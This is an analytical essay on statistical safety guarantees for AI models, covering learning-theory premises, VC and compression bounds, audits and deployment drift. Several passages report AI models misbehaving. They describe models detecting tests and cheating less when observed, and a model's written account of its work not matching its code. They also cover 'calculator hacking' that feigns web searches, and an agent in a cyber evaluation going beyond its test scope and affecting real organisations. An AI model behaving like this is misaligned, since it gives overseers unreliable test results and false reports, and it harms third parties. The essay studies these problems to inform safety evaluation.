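Learning theorems and audits both give an error rate that a predictor is unlikely to exceed in any of k contexts. A developer needs seven premises to conclude from a learning theorem that an AI model behaves acceptably wherever people use it.

1. The contexts of use are a known list, or mixtures of the contexts on it.
2. The samples come from each context in the same way as prompts do in deployment.
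3. The loss records the behaviour that matters.
4. OPT is small, so some model in the class does well in every context.
5. The capacity of the class is small compared with the amount of data.
6. Training reaches the min-max solution.
7. A low average error within each context is enough.

If all seven premises hold, the model's error is at most OPT + ε in every context, which is small enough for its behaviour to be acceptable. The premises about OPT, capacity and training matter only if the developer argues from how the model learned. An audit of the finished model measures the failure rates directly, so it needs only the other four premises, which therefore matter most for statistical safety guarantees.

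### Contexts that change after release

The guarantee still holds if only the proportions of the known contexts change, but it does not cover new kinds of use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how quickly real use drifts. The researchers, working at OpenAI, tried to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. They took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, let the new model write the next reply, and graded it. Their data came from about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

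For GPT-5.4, they estimate that the change in users' conversations since the previous model would alone have thrown off any forecast by at most a factor of about 2.5. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Ordinary chat therefore seems to change slowly enough for old conversations to remain useful. Still, with an error of a factor of 2.5, a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could actually be 1 in 4,000.

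The sample excluded business customers, API use, OpenAI's coding tool and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do. For example, if a new version is the first that can make payments, the old conversations contain no decisions about making them.

### Tests that a model can recognise

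A language model may detect that a prompt is part of a test and respond differently, whereas a cutoff on a blood value gives the same answer in a clinical trial as on a ward. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It classified as tests 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation and 5.38% of real conversations. Most of these judgements seem to have relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

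In the worst case, a model could misbehave exactly when this detector did not flag a test. It would then fail in about 95% of real conversations but in at most 1.1% of the tests. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.2 does this, but its scores on those tests could not rule it out.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured the same ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main companies did best. These scores suggest less reliable detection than the OpenAI figures, probably because the transcripts differed. Li and colleagues also found that some of the variation in scores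 depended on which model had written a real transcript, so style can affect the measurement.

A model that can detect a test may not behave differently in it, and direct evidence that models do is recent and limited. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without that line and 53% with it. The experiment covers one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

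Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32–36% for earlier models. A score of 6 means that internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. cheema objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so a reader cannot correct the test results for it. The direction is not obvious because, as Li and colleagues note, a model may also behave worse in a test if it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

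Other studies find little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that awareness a model puts into words has limited influence on its behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites contrary results from tests for scheming, in which reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions and removing that reasoning could increase them. The findings may differ partly because researchers use "awareness" to mean different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

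A model that never mentions a test may still have detected it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its developers' safety evaluations as in ordinary use, but the report does not take this as proof that Beam was unaware of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of each of the six models studied.

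Tests built from real conversations avoid many of the cues that reveal a test. In the OpenAI study, when GPT-5.2 replied to real conversations, three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Realism is harder to achieve with tools, because files and services have to respond to a coding agent's actions. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate those responses. At first, a judge mistook the imitation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. When the second model had access to the original code and to records of earlier tool calls, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

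This remedy needs real examples to copy. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the files and tools are.

### What the loss and the benchmark leave out

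A theorem about a loss function gives no guarantee about behaviour that the loss does not measure. For example, GPT-5.1 introduced what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A loss that covered only known kinds of misbehaviour would not have detected this. Williams and colleagues find that an automated search through simulated conversations would have revealed it before release, but this is only one fairly common behaviour. Their graders also judged only the last reply in each conversation, and for deception they often relied on the model's written reasoning, which may be less informative in future models.

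People can also misjudge the results. When peralice's grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected errors in the grader, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in that account differed from those in the model's code.

Even with the right loss, OPT may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. Suppose nurses and teenagers use the same assistant, and 2% of the requests in each context are identical questions about drug doses that it should answer for nurses and refuse for teenagers. If nothing in the input identifies the user, this is the same conflict as the one between hospitals with different diagnostic criteria, and any model will have an error rate of at least 1% in at least one context. Training cannot remove this error unless the input includes information about the user.

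In their work on unseen domains, Dwork and colleagues give an error of 30% everywhere as an example of a mild but meaningful threshold. A safety claim usually needs a far lower threshold, which requires more samples. With d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the bound of Zhang and Zhou gives about 11 million samples if OPT is 0 and 1.1 billion if OPT is 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The most direct way to show that OPT is small is to produce a model with a low measured error in every context, but a developer who has such a model can rely on the measurement and no longer needs the learning theorem.

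### The capacity of a billion-parameter network

The running example has a VC dimension of 1,000. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, show how much larger the figure is for neural networks. They study networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For W parameters in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension is between

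c·W·L·log(W/L) and C·W·L·log W,

where c and C are constants.

The lower bound comes from a network that works like a lookup table. It stores a string of m binary digits in each of n parameters. An input specifies a parameter and a position, and the remaining layers extract the digit at that position, so the network can give any combination of labels to n·m inputs. For a network with a billion parameters and 33 layers, choosing m = 114 and n of about 900 million gives a VC dimension of at least 100 billion. Bartlett and colleagues' explicit upper bound for this size is about 1.4 trillion.

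If d = 100 billion and ε = 0.05, the sample sizes, ignoring constants, are d/ε = 2 trillion in the realizable case and d/ε² = 40 trillion in the agnostic case. Adding k = 100 to d barely changes these sizes, so with an additive rate a hundred contexts need hardly more data than one. If the output must be a single member of the class, the multiplicative rate dk/ε² gives 4 quadrillion. For comparison, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts the most efficient use of computing power at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for this network.

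The lookup table needs parameters with more than a hundred binary digits. If each parameter has 16 bits, a billion parameters have at most 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the VC dimension is at most 16 billion. The required sample is still in the trillions. Language models also contain attention layers, which the ReLU theorem does not cover, but the limit from counting bits applies to them too.

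### Bounds from compression

A trained network may be much simpler than the most complex network of the same size. Suppose a developer can describe the trained model in L bits, using a code fixed before seeing the data. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The proof resembles the one for finite classes, but divides the permitted failure probability unequally among the models. A model with an L-bit description gets a 2^(−L) share, so models with shorter descriptions have tighter bounds.

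Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first bounds of this kind for pretrained language models that were better than random guessing. They treated each document as one example. Because there were far fewer documents than parameters, they had to compress the models until the generated text became ungrammatical.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead. Tokens in a document are not independent, but an inequality for dependent sequences still applies if one compares each token with the possible next tokens after the same preceding text. For LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters, the paper proves that the model's first choice of next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The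 limit for the 70-billion-parameter version is 58.3%, because its larger compressed size outweighs its better fit.

Finzi and colleagues obtained bounds that improve with scale, partly because a larger model's loss varies less from token to token. The loss in nats is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In their illustrative example, the training loss is about 2 nats, random guessing would give about 11, and the bound puts the true loss at most 1.8 above the training loss. That guarantees a typical probability of about 1 in 45 for the correct token, compared with 1 in 7 on the training text and 1 in 50,000 for guessing.

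*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the shortest descriptions so far. Its method describes a "student" model by how the model learned.

1. The student generates possible training texts from a known random seed.
2. A "teacher" model, trained on real data, selects texts for the student to learn from.
3. The description records only the selections, because anyone with the seed can regenerate the texts.

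A selection takes few bits when teacher and student already agree, so the description's length depends on what the student still has to learn rather than on its number of parameters. For models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the description takes about one bit per parameter, and less as models grow. With Finzi and colleagues' other illustrative values, one bit per parameter reduces the gap from 1.8 nats to about 0.66 nats. The bound applies to the student, which only approximates the teacher.

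These results are a large advance on VC bounds, but they concern average next-token prediction. A gap of 0.66 nats would allow a model to match its training loss on 93% of the text and guess at random on the other 7%, which could include all the text from one context. Lotfi and colleagues state that their token bound covers new continuations of text seen in training, but not continuations of unseen text. They argue that the bounded quantity is still informative, because an estimate of it correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks across several GPT-2 models. Finzi and colleagues concede that the quality of generated text may be more relevant than next-token loss.

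Good prediction and good behaviour can conflict. Versions of LLaMA2 fine-tuned for dialogue had worse bounds than the original models, although this fine-tuning is meant to make a model more useful and safer in conversation.

A developer could apply the compression formula directly to harmful behaviour by assigning a loss of 1 to each harmful response. For a model with a billion-bit description, a margin of five percentage points would require about 140 billion independent, graded responses from a single context, compared with 740 under the audit bound for a finished model.

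Even with enough data, training would still be a problem. For a language model, each ERM call in the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues would require finding the best possible network for a new weighting of the data, which gradient training does not guarantee. The algorithm would also produce a mixture of networks, which would be difficult to derandomise for the reasons Larsen and colleagues identified. Group DRO trains a single network, but in some experiments it brought little benefit when the network could fit every training group.

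### One catastrophic act, or one chosen prompt

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 1,000 failures in ten million conversations. A developer can reasonably accept that if each failure is a wrong opening time for a shop, but not if each is a deleted company database.

Giving serious failures a larger loss does not solve the problem, because the number of tests needed grows with the square of the largest possible loss. Suppose an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 and a catastrophe has a loss of a million. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the average loss in one context to within 0.05 would then take 740 trillion tests instead of 740. The developer could instead aim for at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe in ten billion uses. The catastrophe rate would then have to be below about 1 in a trillion, and showing this with 95% confidence would take three trillion tests without a catastrophe.

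Testing agents can also cause harm. In a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off, so the 21% rate does not carry over to ordinary use. Even a small test may therefore be too dangerous to run with real access, but removing that access makes the test less realistic.

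An attacker can exceed a failure limit that holds in every listed context. Suppose one prompt in a million in some context leads to a harmful answer. That context easily meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, but a user who finds such a prompt can send it every time. The limit doesn't cover this user, whose prompts are not a mixture of the listed contexts. The developer could treat every prompt as its own context, but 20-word prompts from a vocabulary of 1,000 words already give 10^60 contexts.

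### Arguments for and against statistical guarantees

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the industry's main source of evidence for such cases. People who favour quantitative evidence want developers to state expected failure rates before release, so that others can compare them with the actual rates.

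Williams and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. On the kinds that a set of deliberately difficult prompts also covered, their forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time when a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real system, which they expect better engineering to reduce.

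Developers can also make the premises easier to satisfy. If they restrict a model to a few tasks and tools, they can list its contexts and define failure more clearly. After release, they can run the same graders on real traffic, so the samples come from deployment, and keep adding recent conversations to their training and test data. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, and suggested that the most recent traffic may give the best forecasts. But each retrained model needs new tests, and recent data only cover changes that have already happened.

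Monitoring works best for frequent failures. At a million conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about ten cases daily, and a good grader will soon find some. If the failure is a single irreversible act, a monitor that reviews logs afterwards can record it but not prevent it.

In practice, developers combine several kinds of evidence. An April 2026 risk assessment by Anthropic covers usage patterns, experience with earlier models, checks on training data, tests of alignment and evaluation awareness, and monitoring after deployment. The conclusion of such an assessment may be expressed in words rather than numbers. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed its greater uncertainty to the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

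Sceptics mainly reject the premise that test samples resemble deployment. cheema accepts that Anthropic measures evaluation awareness but argues that, without an estimate of its effect, outsiders cannot tell how much to trust the alignment tests. Sceptics can also point out that the loss covers only failures someone has thought to grade, and that a low average loss does not rule out a rare failure. More samples of the same kind would not answer any of these objections.

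OpenAI's forecasts support using statistics for failures that are fairly common, easy to recognise and reversible. The sceptics have the stronger case about rare acts that a model might avoid only under observation, because the statistical claim then depends on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

### A claim that could hold and one that could not

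Suppose a software company receives support messages in 100 fixed queues, one for each combination of ten products and ten languages. A classifier turns each message into 999 numbers and compares a weighted sum with a threshold to decide whether a person should reply. The class of such linear rules has VC dimension 1,000. The company fixes the classifier, draws 1,660 recent messages at random from each queue and has reviewers label all 166,000. The highest observed error rate in any queue is 8%.

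The company can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the classifier's error rate is below 13% in every queue and in any mix of them. All the queues are known, the test messages come from real use, and a fixed linear rule cannot treat a message differently just because it is part of a test. A wrong decision delays a reply, so an average rate is a sensible measure. The claim depends on the reviewers' labels being correct and on future messages in each queue resembling recent ones. It would not cover an eleventh language. If some messages reported overheating batteries, the company would need a separate, stricter limit for those.

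To claim that the classifier is also nearly the best linear rule, the company would need a learning guarantee as well as this audit.

Suppose a developer claims that a general assistant with access to email, code and payments takes a catastrophic action less than once in a billion uses in every context. Even if there were only 100 contexts, showing this with 95% confidence would take 7.6 billion tests in each context, or 760 billion in total, without a single catastrophic action. The tests would have to be independent, with tools that respond as real ones do and a grader that misses no catastrophic action.

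Passing the tests would still not establish the claim, because users would find new purposes for the assistant, some would search for prompts that make it fail, and the developer would have no real conversations on which to base tests of the most dangerous tasks. If the assistant could recognise the tests, it could pass 760 billion of them and still fail much more often in use.
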